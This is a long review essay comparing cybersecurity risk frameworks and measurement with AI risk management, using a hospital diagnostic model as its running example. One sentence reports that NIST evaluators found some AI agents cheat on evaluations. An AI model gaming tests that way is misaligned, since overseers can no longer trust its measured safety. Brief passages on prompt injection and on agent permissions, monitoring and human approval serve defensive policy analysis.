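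The threat-based approach takes the attacker's point of view. Its main tool in cybersecurity is ATT&CK, a catalogue of more than 300 attack techniques maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that also maintains a version for machine learning called ATLAS. In 2023, Ee and colleagues thought such resources too limited to apply to the companies' commitments. They also found that ATLAS described many ways to attack a model but had only one general entry for using a model to harm others. They proposed a second catalogue for such uses, covering disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and warned its future maintainers to consider restricting access because criminals could read it too.

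These examples show that cybersecurity's frameworks can reveal gaps in AI companies' plans, but not that filling those gaps would make a company safer. Even in cybersecurity the benefit is uneven. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of security professionals at 325 British, American and Australian firms, in which 81 per cent of the firms used ATT&CK but only 57 per cent of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools.

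Ee and colleagues also borrow selectively from cybersecurity. They say the threat-based approach does not work for harms without a malicious actor, such as mass unemployment. They note that static analysis, a standard way of searching code for errors, would find mistakes in the program that trains a model but not in the model itself. They look to aviation and self-driving cars for stricter methods of specifying what a model must and must not do. They also say neither the CSF nor the AI RMF focuses on catastrophe, so frontier developers may need measures closer to those that protect military secrets.

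### NIST's profile for AI

NIST has begun to extend its security guidance to AI, much as Grotto and colleagues recommended. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the CSF to three "focus areas". Secure means protecting AI systems, their data and their suppliers. Defend means using AI to protect an organisation, for example by sorting thousands of security alerts. Thwart means withstanding attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing fraudulent emails.

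For each of the CSF's 106 detailed outcomes, the draft by Megas and colleagues gives general advice about AI and a priority for each focus area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational, which they say does not mean low). They admit that these priorities are subjective. One outcome, for instance, is that an organisation understands which services it depends on. This gets a 1 under Secure, because staff need to know which parts of the business rely on AI and what to do when it makes a mistake. It gets a 2 under Defend and a 3 under Thwart.

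Megas and colleagues wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where they found nothing special about AI. The phrase appears in 13 of the 24 focus-area entries for the first eight outcomes, all of which concern governance. This count gives a rough idea of how much existing guidance applies to AI, but one would expect AI to make the least difference in governance, and some of those outcomes also come with general advice about AI. A count for the technical outcomes would be a harder test of the claim that cybersecurity's controls also work for AI.

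The profile deals only with cybersecurity. It would help the hospital stop an intruder from tampering with its model, and might prompt managers to tell radiologists about the model's known weaknesses. But it would not lead the hospital to check whether the model works equally well for patients who are standing and lying down. It also assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, which a small clinic may not. Even within security, Megas and colleagues concede that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data.

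The profile is unfinished. After comments closed in January 2026, NIST held three online working sessions in April and May on the draft's contents, technical detail and usability. It had planned to release a fuller draft during 2026, and the final profile is supposed to show how it relates to the AI RMF. In mid-November, NIST still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments".

### What companies told NIST about agents

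AI agents are a more recent test of the presumption, because they did not exist in their present form when Grotto and colleagues wrote. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments filed in March 2026 in response to NIST's questions about securing agents. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi took this view, as did two trade associations and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

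Many of the same comments treated agents as different in kind from ordinary software and chatbots. An agent's reasoning can vary between runs, it acts with delegated authority, it remembers earlier work, and it can take many steps faster than a person can follow. Boston Consulting Group wrote that the question had shifted from what a model could generate to what a system had permission to do.

The two positions are compatible if reform can handle a difference in kind, and the comments on identity suggest how. NIST already has guidelines for verifying people's identities online. Many respondents thought these were the right foundation for agents but incomplete. They wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, limited permissions, and an owner who could withdraw those permissions at machine speed. A hospital could then let an agent read the appointments diary but not cancel bookings,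 and lock it out within a second if it tried.

Other proposals also adapt familiar controls. Respondents recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible, running them in isolated environments and monitoring them. Several wanted human approval for the most consequential actions, and Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without anyone checking. But some respondents said older guidance was inadequate. Several said that a model's refusals were not enough to protect against prompt injection, and Anthropic and Microsoft said that federal incident rules do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

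This agreement is limited evidence, partly because NIST encouraged it by pointing respondents to its existing frameworks and asking whether those frameworks needed extensions for agents. NIST also asked about security, so the answers provide little evidence about bias or bad medical advice. Wallsten and Oh Lam name supporters of each position without counting them, so "most common" could mean a large majority or just the biggest group.

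Many respondents also had money at stake. Okta, which sells identity services, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and Wallsten and Oh Lam say several firms promoted their own designs as the basis for a standard. If NIST chose one of these designs, the firm behind it would gain a lasting advantage. Security companies benefit when customers see agents as a security problem, and firms that already comply with the CSF would rather add to it than start again. The trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, which suits members who would have to pay for anything stricter.

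The respondents may still be right. They include companies that would lose customers if their agents leaked data, and the Georgetown centre sells no security products. Wallsten and Oh Lam also think the market is too fragmented for one firm to dictate the framework. The agreement is best read as evidence that people who build and protect these systems expect familiar controls to work once adapted, and as weaker evidence that those controls will be enough. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable, which means failing no more than once in 1,000 to 100,000 tasks. They said today's agents fall short of that, and better log-in rules would not close the gap.

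Voluntary guidance may also bind companies more than it appears to. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require companies to follow it. One trade association warned that standards designed around the resources of the largest firms could shut out small developers. Grotto and colleagues did not discuss this drawback of extending old frameworks, although a new framework could have the same effect.

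### Safety and security together

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, agree with critics such as Khlaaf that protecting a system differs from protecting the world from it. But like defenders such as Lin and colleagues, they think that anyone managing AI risk has to do both. They also think that safety and security experts each have knowledge the other group lacks. They point out that NIST already divides the work this way in the AI RMF, where it recommends the CSF for security and tells readers to learn about safety from fields such as transport and healthcare.

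A safety engineer usually tries to reduce the average harm a model does over the inputs it will receive in normal use, while a security engineer tries to reduce the maximum harm over all the inputs an attacker could choose. If a hospital's model fails disastrously on one scan in a million and reads 10,000 scans a year, the hospital can expect one such failure in a century, but an attacker who knows how to produce that scan can cause the failure every time.

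An organisation that considers only safety or only security will miss risks. American medical-device makers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity, which Congress made a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, which contains the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. Conversely, a security specialist may dismiss a cheap safeguard because a determined attacker could get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents.

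Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated text, show why the distinction between safety and security matters for policy. A watermark can be useful for safety because it lets readers know that a machine wrote the text, and most people won't bother to remove it. But it is a weak security measure, since an attacker can remove the pattern by rewording the text. A legislator who requires watermarks for safety may wrongly expect them to work against attackers too.

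This position fits well with the reform-first approach because the safety rules for cars and medical devices are existing guidance, like the CSF. Decisions are harder when the two aims conflict. If training the hospital's model to resist attacks made the model less accurate, the hospital might have to accept a few more missed lung diagnoses each year in return for protection against an attack that may never happen. Its managers would consider the risk of attack under the CSF and count the missed diagnoses under medical safety rules, but they would still have to decide how many missed diagnoses the protection was worth.

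## Measurement in cybersecurity and in AI

The hospital's managers can weigh missed diagnoses against protection from attack only if they can estimate both. The staff can run the model on old scans and count the collapsed lungs it misses, but they have no comparable way to estimate how likely someone is to attack the model next year. Critics of the analogy claim nearly the opposite, that people can estimate cyber risk but not AI risk.

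The gravest AI risks are far harder to measure than a missed lung, and the critics have good evidence for this. They have much less evidence for their claim that cybersecurity could measure its risks when NIST wrote the CSF.

### Why AI risk is hard to measure

NIST attributes some of the difficulty to the metrics. Institutions often develop them, and they may reflect factors unrelated to the harm in question. People can game a metric or come to rely on it for a purpose its designers did not intend. A metric can also be too simple. If one scan in 100 shows a collapsed lung, a model that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate, and a hospital that compared vendors on accuracy alone might buy it.

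The timing of a test also affects the result. Some risks are inactive when a developer first examines a system and grow as the system adapts, so an early measurement can be correct at the time but mislead people who use the system later.

NIST also points to inscrutability, which can arise because the model is opaque, its behaviour is inherently uncertain, or the developer failed to document how it was made. Only the last problem is easy to fix, since a hospital can refuse to buy a model that lacks proper documentation.

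Comparing a model with the people it assists is hard because AI systems perform tasks differently from humans. A radiologist who overlooks a faint collapsed lung may notice a broken rib on the same scan, whereas a model trained only to find collapsed lungs will not. The two could have the same error rate for collapsed lungs and still differ in their value to patients.

NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, so a lack of measurements supports neither a critic who calls a system dangerous nor a vendor who calls it safe.

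### Cybersecurity before the CSF

In 2005 the INFOSEC Research Council's members included the main US government sponsors of computer security research, among them NIST. The council's *Hard Problem List* (2005) set out eight problems that researchers were unlikely to solve within five to ten years without a concerted effort. The eighth was how to measure the security of a large organisation. The council's first list, drafted in 1997, had also included metrics.

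According to the council, officials and company leaders could not answer basic questions about their organisations, such as how secure they were, whether they had become more secure over the past year, how they compared with their peers, or how much difference a new tool would make. They therefore had to depend on the judgement of their security staff.

Some of the council's explanations closely resemble NIST's later remarks about AI. Technology, threats and users changed so quickly that past data were a poor guide to the future, and organisations were reluctant to share information about attacks. The council thought it "almost impossible" to estimate what a previously unseen event would cost an entire organisation.

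The council also explained how accurate records could mislead. If attackers try to break into a bank 1,000 times a year and a bakery 10 times, and the bank stops 99 per cent of attempts while the bakery stops 80 per cent, the bank suffers 10 break-ins and the bakery two. Anyone who compared only their security budgets and break-ins would conclude that spending money on security causes break-ins. Better detection makes the bank look even worse. If it detects nine of its 10 break-ins and the bakery detects one of its two, the bank records nine times as many break-ins as the bakery, rather than five times as many, and nobody knows how many went unrecorded. Attackers also move on when a target becomes harder to break into, so if the bank improves its defences, its neighbours may suffer more break-ins even though their security has not changed.

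The council endorsed an ambitious goal, which was that within 10 years people should be able to quantify and manage the risks of information systems at least as well as financial risks. It warned that the comparison had limits, because changing a single bit in a program can turn something very secure into something completely insecure, while financial models deal mostly in quantities that vary smoothly. (Finance was also about to become a less attractive model, since many banks' risk calculations failed badly in the crisis of 2008.)

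The 10 years ended in 2015, the year after NIST published the CSF. In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security still had a page online, *Enterprise Level Security Metrics and Usability*, which described the lack of sound and practical metrics as "severely hampering progress" in research and engineering.

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed a large part of the academic work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008, recording what each method measured, what its inventors assumed and how they had tested it. Many had borrowed assumptions from fields such as economics and reliability engineering without good evidence that they held for computers under attack. For example, an engineer may reasonably assume that one pump's failure does not affect another's, but an attacker who has broken into one computer will try the same method on others.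 Few researchers had compared their methods with data from systems in real use, so Verendel could not tell which methods worked.

*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2010) replied that Verendel had tested too broad a claim, that numbers can represent security correctly. Nobody can represent health correctly with numbers either, but doctors can usefully measure many aspects of it. The objection is fair and applies equally to AI. The hospital's count of missed lungs does not capture everything that could go wrong with the model, but the managers are much better off having it.

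Most of NIST's difficulties with AI had a counterpart in cybersecurity, as the table shows.

| Difficulty in measuring AI risk | Counterpart in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| People oversimplify metrics, game them or rely on them too much. | The INFOSEC Research Council warned that metrics often reduce a many-sided situation to one dimension, and that their promoters overrate them. |
| Developers may not disclose how they measured risk. | Organisations were reluctant to share information about threats and attacks. |
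| Risks change after someone has measured them. | Threats, technology and users changed too fast for past data to be reliable. |
| Laboratory results may not hold in real use. | Verendel found that researchers had seldom tested their methods against data from real use. |
| Nobody can fully inspect how the system works. | The likeness is partial. Engineers could read a program's code, but they could not know how many attacks they had missed. |
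| Human performance is hard to use as a baseline. | There is no close counterpart, since few security products replace an expert's judgement in the way a diagnostic model may. |

### How one answer can add $10 billion

Many of the cybercrime cost figures that officials and executives quoted in those years came from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011), showed how unreliable such figures were.

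Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how much they lost to identity theft last year and wants an estimate for a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so the company multiplies every reported dollar by 200,000. If one respondent falsely reports a loss of $50,000, the national estimate rises by $10 billion.

Pollsters can safely do the same multiplication when they ask about voting, because each person has only one vote and no single answer can count for much. But losses from crime are very unequal. Florêncio and Herley modelled them with a Pareto distribution, a formula that economists also use for wealth. In this model, the worst-hit fraction *P* of victims bears a share of all losses equal to *P* raised to the power (α − 2)/(α − 1), where α is above 2 and falls towards 2 as losses become more concentrated. If losses are as concentrated as household wealth in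 the United States, for which α is about 2.32, the worst-hit 5 per cent of victims bear about 48 per cent of them.

The problem is worse because few people are victims. If a crime affects 2 per cent of the population, a survey of 1,000 people will reach about 20 victims. One person makes up 5 per cent of that group, and about half of the national estimate then depends on that person's answer. Real losses may be more concentrated than this. Among complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center that were passed to the police, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. In a Pareto distribution with that mean and median, 1 per cent of the victims would bear 78 per cent of the losses.

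Errors in crime surveys do not cancel out. A victim who forgets a loss of $500 lowers the total by $500, but someone who exaggerates can raise it by any amount. If 1 per cent of people are victims and another 1 per cent habitually make things up, as many as half of the reported losses could be invented. Victims may also be more likely than others to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely, the survey will make the crime look about five times as common as it is.

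Surveys by the US Federal Trade Commission illustrate the danger. The commission's estimate of the cost of identity theft was $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. In the 2006 survey, which reached 4,917 people, its staff discarded two answers as inconsistent or not really about identity theft. They would have added $37.3 billion and brought the total to about $53 billion, close to the estimates for the other years. Much of the apparent fall and rise in crime may therefore be due to the decision to discard those two answers.

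Other published figures varied even more. Within about two years, authorities' estimates of the scale of cybercrime ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion, although some were of victims' losses and others were of criminals' revenue. An AT&T executive gave the highest figure in written testimony to a US Senate committee in 2009. Insurers had a strong financial reason to find better numbers but had not done so. In 2010 an executive at the insurer Chubb said the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data".

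Statisticians know how to survey unevenly distributed quantities such as wealth. The US Survey of Consumer Finances included 3,824 ordinary households and another 438 deliberately chosen from the richest groups. But the rich are easier to identify in advance than future victims of theft. Florêncio and Herley calculated that a survey would need more than a million respondents to estimate losses from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) as accurately as a large government survey had estimated losses from credit-card fraud.

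Their criticism concerns estimates of total losses. A company could still measure parts of its own security, such as how many computers lacked the latest updates and how long its staff took to install them. But the link between these measurements and the harm they were supposed to prevent was weak. AI developers have a similar problem today, and surveys of harm from AI will be just as unreliable as those loss estimates if a few victims bear most of the harm.

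### Progress in cybersecurity

The defenders' claim that cybersecurity is badly measured is strongest for the years before the CSF. Researchers have learned more since then. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed the empirical studies and found that neither typical nor extreme losses from cyber incidents are exceptional. Stock markets now react less severely to incidents than they once did. Researchers still disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, even though the field is decades old.

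Woods and Böhme also proposed a way round the problem of the bank and the bakery. Because nobody can observe an organisation's security directly, they suggest that analysts infer it from several visible signs. An analyst might judge a company's security from how promptly it installs updates and how few of its computers are exposed to the internet, and judge separately how attractive it is to criminals. Comparing the bank with organisations that face a similar number of attacks would show that its spending does some good. Woods and Böhme warn that simpler statistics give spurious results, and that studying only the harm encourages fatalism because it doesn't show which precautions help.

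These advances have not answered the questions that the INFOSEC Research Council raised in 2005. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues report that organisations still largely cannot estimate their exposure to cyber risk or compare their security with that of their peers. Both tasks require industry-wide data on defences, incidents and losses, which companies have considered too sensitive to share. The paper proposes pooling the data through cryptographic computing, which lets a group calculate a total or an average without any member seeing another's figures. For example, a hospital could learn that it installs updates more slowly than most others without learning which hospital is the slowest.

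Measurement in cybersecurity has therefore improved somewhat since 2005, and a defender of the cybersecurity model who says that the field still cannot measure anything is exaggerating. But NIST published the first version of the CSF in 2014 without waiting for this progress. Anyone who opposes writing an AI framework because measurement is poor would have had the same reason to oppose the CSF.

### The state of AI measurement

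AI researchers can measure a model's abilities much better than they can measure the resulting risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to estimate the risks of advanced AI mostly stop at tests of ability. They argue that an ability is a source of risk, so a test score is only an input to a risk estimate.

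Suppose a test reveals that a model can write code to exploit a flaw in hospital software. To estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know how many criminal groups will try this, how often they will succeed and how much each success will cost. If 50 groups try in a year, one in five succeeds and each success costs $2 million, the expected loss is 50 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $20 million. The test helps the analyst estimate only the success rate, and only partly, because hospitals differ in their defences. The other two figures have to come from elsewhere, and cybersecurity has always struggled to provide figures like these.

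Touzet and colleagues want developers to start with scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, then estimate how likely and how damaging each step is. The scenarios published so far usually deal with a single subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do not follow the whole chain. Researchers have also tended to quantify what is easy to measure instead of the steps that matter most. More work would fix some of these faults, but others come from a lack of past incidents, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the opacity of trained models.

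*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) looks for unsolved problems in each stage of risk management. It notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate the rise of general-purpose models, and that there is still no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of such models. It separates problems that nobody knows how to solve from those where experts agree on a solution but organisations have not put it into practice. A critic who uses the measurement problem to reject frameworks like the CSF can rely only on the first kind, since a framework may be a good way to get organisations to do what experts already recommend.

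The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but does not define them. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that experts did not agree on what those methods were. They compared two proposals. In one, analysts build detailed scenarios and estimate the risk of each. In the other, analysts use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those before it.

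The links between steps matter because a chain of unlikely steps may be more likely than it looks. Suppose an attacker has to get past a log-in system and then the staff who monitor the network, and one attacker in 10 can beat each. If the two are unrelated, one attacker in 100 will beat both. But if the same skilled 10 per cent can beat both, the true figure is one in 10. A Bayesian network can represent this, whereas Jackson and colleagues say that some simpler models, including some in the style of FAIR, treat the steps as unrelated or only weakly related. AI makes the mistake more dangerous, since a more capable AI model could improve an attacker's chances at every step. But a Bayesian network needs many probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate accurately.

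Jackson and colleagues object that cyber methods suit human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. This is a good reason not to apply those methods to AI unchanged. But if criminals now use AI that improves every few months, the methods will also become less reliable for ordinary cyber risk. The two fields would then become more alike, because cybersecurity would become harder to measure.

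Whether AI risk is harder to measure than cyber risk depends on the harm. Ordinary AI errors are often easier to measure than cyber losses, because they are frequent and nobody is trying to hide them. If a hospital tests an AI model on 200 old scans with a confirmed collapsed lung and the model misses 10, staff can estimate the miss rate at 5 per cent and be fairly confident that it lies between about 3 and 9 per cent. The estimate holds only while new patients resemble past ones.

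Crimes committed with AI are about as hard to measure as other cybercrime, for much the same reasons. Offenders conceal what they do and change their methods, and victims may not notice or report the crime. An investigator also has to work out whether AI made any difference, since a fraudster who used a chatbot to write an email might have written it without one.

The critics' case is strongest for catastrophes. Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without causing a disaster. Its true rate of disaster could still be as high as about three in 10,000, because an agent with that rate would get through 10,000 tasks safely about one time in 20. At that rate, a company that gave the agent a million tasks a day could expect 300 disasters a day. To rule out a rate of one disaster a year with the same confidence, the company would have to run more than a billion test tasks without a disaster,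 and the calculation would still assume that the tests resembled real work. NIST's own evaluators have found that some agents cheat on evaluations, which makes that assumption doubtful. Cybersecurity also lacks good estimates for its worst cases, but its researchers can study many smaller incidents of a similar kind.

The measurement difference therefore counts against the process claim mainly for catastrophic risks. An organisation can rank its ordinary AI errors more confidently than its cyber risks, and can rank the risk of crime committed with AI about as well as that of other crime.

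### Whether security frameworks helped anyway

Cybersecurity and AI can be equally bad at measuring risk without cybersecurity being a good model for AI. Anyone recommending the CSF as a model also has to show that security frameworks did some good even though organisations measured their risks badly. Most of the evidence for that would have to come from the same bad measurements, so arguing that nobody could measure cyber risk makes it harder to prove that the CSF reduced it.

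They can try to avoid the problem by pointing to how a safeguard works. A hospital with working backups can restore its files after a ransomware attack, and nobody needs a national loss estimate to see that this is useful. But the hospital might have made backups without the CSF, so the argument supports the backups more than the framework.

The longer history of security standards is discouraging. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, reviews it in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, which Microsoft published. He begins in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one computer at once and US defence and intelligence agencies began to worry that ordinary users would see classified data. Many experts wanted to set security standards and test whether computers met them. Sixty years later, Baker considers this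 approach the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found, but "at best a partial success".

The best-known early attempt was the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating the security of computer systems. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes how it came out of the government's move from funding research and building secure systems to evaluating commercial products. The ratings were meant to help government buyers, and many people hoped they would also help private customers. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, thought they had failed to do so. He blamed expensive testing, which only a few laboratories could carry out, and ratings that did not suit civilian needs.

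The CSF avoids these faults, since an organisation can follow it without paying a laboratory and can adapt it to its own business. But an organisation can also say that it follows the CSF without anyone having tested its defences, whereas a product had to pass a test to get an Orange Book rating. Governments that want independent tests of AI models before release would be following the Orange Book's approach more than the CSF's, and should expect similar trouble with cost and a shortage of qualified testers.

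*Quantifying Risk* (Bobrow, 2021), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute in Washington, gives the most direct assessment of the CSF. Bobrow credits the framework with putting risk at the centre of how organisations think and talk about cybersecurity. But it did not give them the tools to measure and manage that risk, and in Bobrow's view the results fell short of what people had hoped for.

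Bobrow also says that cybersecurity was in worse shape than ever "by any measure". That is too strong. Woods and Böhme found that researchers were divided over the trend in data breaches and that stock markets were reacting less severely to incidents. Even if security did get worse, the CSF may have limited the decline. Simply comparing organisations that use the framework with those that do not would not show whether it helped, because the users may, like the bank, be larger, richer and more attractive to criminals.

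Agreeing on what success means would also help. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* criticises policymakers for rarely defining the results they want from cybersecurity. When they do, they tend to choose absolutes such as "prevent catastrophe" or "defeat ransomware", which are hard to achieve and useless for judging gradual progress. A government that had aimed in 2014 to halve the number of hospitals that lose access to their records could have checked whether it succeeded.

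The CSF's popularity is weaker evidence that it works than it seems. Choi (2025) notes in *NIST's Software UnStandards* that Ohio gives businesses some legal protection in data breach lawsuits if they have adopted appropriate safeguards, such as those in the CSF. This gives companies good reason to follow the framework even if it doesn't prevent breaches. Legislators may have chosen the CSF because experts broadly agree on its contents. But experts also believed in the Orange Book, so their agreement is only some evidence in the CSF's favor.

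The evidence is better for individual safeguards. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2023) gathered studies that tested whether particular measures worked. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing the points where an outsider could get in, was consistently the most effective. Patch cadence, or how quickly an organisation installs software fixes, came next. They had to collect this evidence from academic papers and industry reports because no authority gathers it and ranks the safeguards.

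That ranking may place some useful measures too low because they have been studied less. Researchers can often see from outside whether a company has left a server exposed or failed to update it, but they cannot easily see how well it trains its staff. Some of the industry reports may also come from companies that sell the products in question. Still, the results suggest that an organisation should do a few things quickly and well, whereas the CSF lists 106 outcomes and leaves the organisation to decide which come first.

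Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) ran into this problem when it designed a programme to assess the security of local governments in the state. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains that its staff could not reasonably adopt any existing standard in full, so they looked for systematic studies and built a shorter list. A town with two IT staff needs to know which five jobs to do first, and it cannot learn that from a framework that leaves every outcome to local judgement.

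The two best-supported safeguards do not carry over to AI equally well. The hospital can reduce the number of people and systems that can send images to its model. It can also promptly update the software around the model, but there may be no quick fix for a weakness the model learned in training. Anyone who cites the evidence on patching to defend cybersecurity as a model for AI therefore has to show that something similar, such as retraining, works as reliably.

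On this evidence, AI risk and cyber risk are both hard to measure, but that is not a reason to copy the CSF. The framework's supporters cannot point to a measured fall in harm. Nobody has shown that it failed, however, and its inventories and clear lines of responsibility may well have helped organisations adopt the safeguards that work.

Supporters of the AI RMF could test whether it reduces ordinary errors. A group of hospitals could adopt the framework's Measure function one after another, in random order, and count the collapsed lungs their models missed before and after. A similar trial of the CSF would have been much harder to run, because most hospitals would have had no serious break-in during it, and some that did might never have noticed.

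## People and organisations as points of attack

Researchers can run trials of whether training stops people from clicking on fraudulent emails because these clicks, unlike serious break-ins, are common enough to study. The results are relevant to the critics' claim that AI risk is "sociotechnical", meaning that it comes from people, institutions and technology together, and that cyber risk, by contrast, is a technical problem of machines and data.

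The critics are right that AI is sociotechnical. A diagnostic model, for example, helps patients only if radiologists know when to rely on its results. But by 2000 there was already good evidence that cybersecurity was sociotechnical too.

### A worm and a password rule

On 4 May 2000, office workers in Asia began to receive emails with an attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU. Its full name included "TXT", as a text file's name might, but it was a program. Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, explained that the ILOVEYOU worm had no effect unless someone ran the attachment. It then overwrote picture and music files, tried to install a program that stole passwords, and sent copies of itself to everyone in the victim's address books, so the next recipients got it from someone they knew.

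Organisations failed as well as individuals. The FBI's centre for warning of such attacks heard about the worm at 5:45 a.m. Washington time but did not post an alert on its website until 11 a.m. Of 20 federal agencies that the auditors spoke to, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users and only two from the federal centre that was sending out warnings by phone and fax. Some agencies blocked every message that mentioned ILOVEYOU, including warnings about the worm.

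Seven of the 20 agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they didn't use Microsoft Outlook, the email program through which the worm spread. Brock also reported that the Commerce and Justice departments and one Treasury bureau received many infected messages, but few staff opened the attachment because they were suspicious of unexpected emails. The episode therefore offered some support for both better software and better training.

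Five months earlier, Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied why people break password rules. They collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a company in the construction sector. Half the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher.

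Adams and Sasse blamed poor password security mostly on the rules and the way security departments explained them, while the departments tended to blame careless users. One employee had to choose a new password every month, could not remember it, and wrote it down. Another thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. Many users did not know how password-cracking worked, or that names and dictionary words were the easiest passwords to crack, because the departments told them as little as possible for fear of helping attackers.

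Some rules also clashed with the way people worked. The technology company gave each employee a separate password for teamwork, but the teams wanted to share passwords. The construction company made staff use group passwords for personal information such as email, and they objected. They still took excellent care of their own passwords, apparently because they could see that the threats were real.

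The sample was small and not random, so its percentages do not describe office workers in general. The explanation has held up better than the percentages. All else being equal, a monthly password change limits the damage from a stolen password, but it can also lead people to write the new password on a note stuck to the screen.

### The human element in breaches

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security incidents, using data from almost 100 organisations. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them between November 2024 and October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. The "human element" was present in 62 per cent of these breaches, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, a change Verizon thinks too small to need much explanation. In healthcare the share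 was 54 per cent, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

The category covers only what people contribute unintentionally, so an employee who sells patients' records does not count. A chart from the 2025 edition, which the security company DomainTools reproduces, shows the category's main parts. Credential abuse, or logging in with someone else's password, featured in 32 per cent of breaches. Social actions such as phishing featured in 23 per cent, errors in 14 per cent, and people's interaction with malicious software in 7 per cent. These figures add up to 76 per cent instead of the category's 60 because a breach can involve more than one of them.

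Including credential abuse makes the category very broad. A thief may get a password from an employee who typed it into a fake website, or from another company's database, in which case the employee's only mistake may have been reusing it.

The figure also does not mean that most attackers start by fooling someone. Leaving aside errors and misuse by insiders, Verizon found that attackers most often got in through a software flaw, at 31 per cent. Phishing accounted for 16 per cent, credential abuse for 13 per cent and "pretexting" for 6 per cent. In pretexting, the attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story, often over the phone. The share for credential abuse rises to 39 per cent if its use at any later stage of a breach is included.

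Software flaws are also partly an organisational problem, because organisations decide how quickly to fix them. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. One reason was that the median organisation had more of these flaws to fix, 16 compared with 11 the year before. Verizon does not count slow patching as part of the human element, so its 62 per cent figure probably gives too much weight to gullible individuals and too little to overstretched organisations.

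### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Many organisations respond to phishing by training their staff. The best test of whether this works is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health in 2023.

The hospital system randomly assigned its employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated email immediately saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to the email the employee had just fallen for. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message. The researchers used ten emails and varied their order so that no group would look better because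 it had received easier ones.

Training almost certainly reduced failures, but the effect was small. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. Giving each of the ten emails equal weight, about 13.8 per cent of untrained employees clicked, compared with about 12.0 per cent of trained ones. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to about 14 per cent.

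The difference is smaller still from an attacker's point of view, because one click may be enough. If an attacker emails 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent at a click rate of 13.8 per cent and about 92 per cent at a rate of 12.0 per cent.

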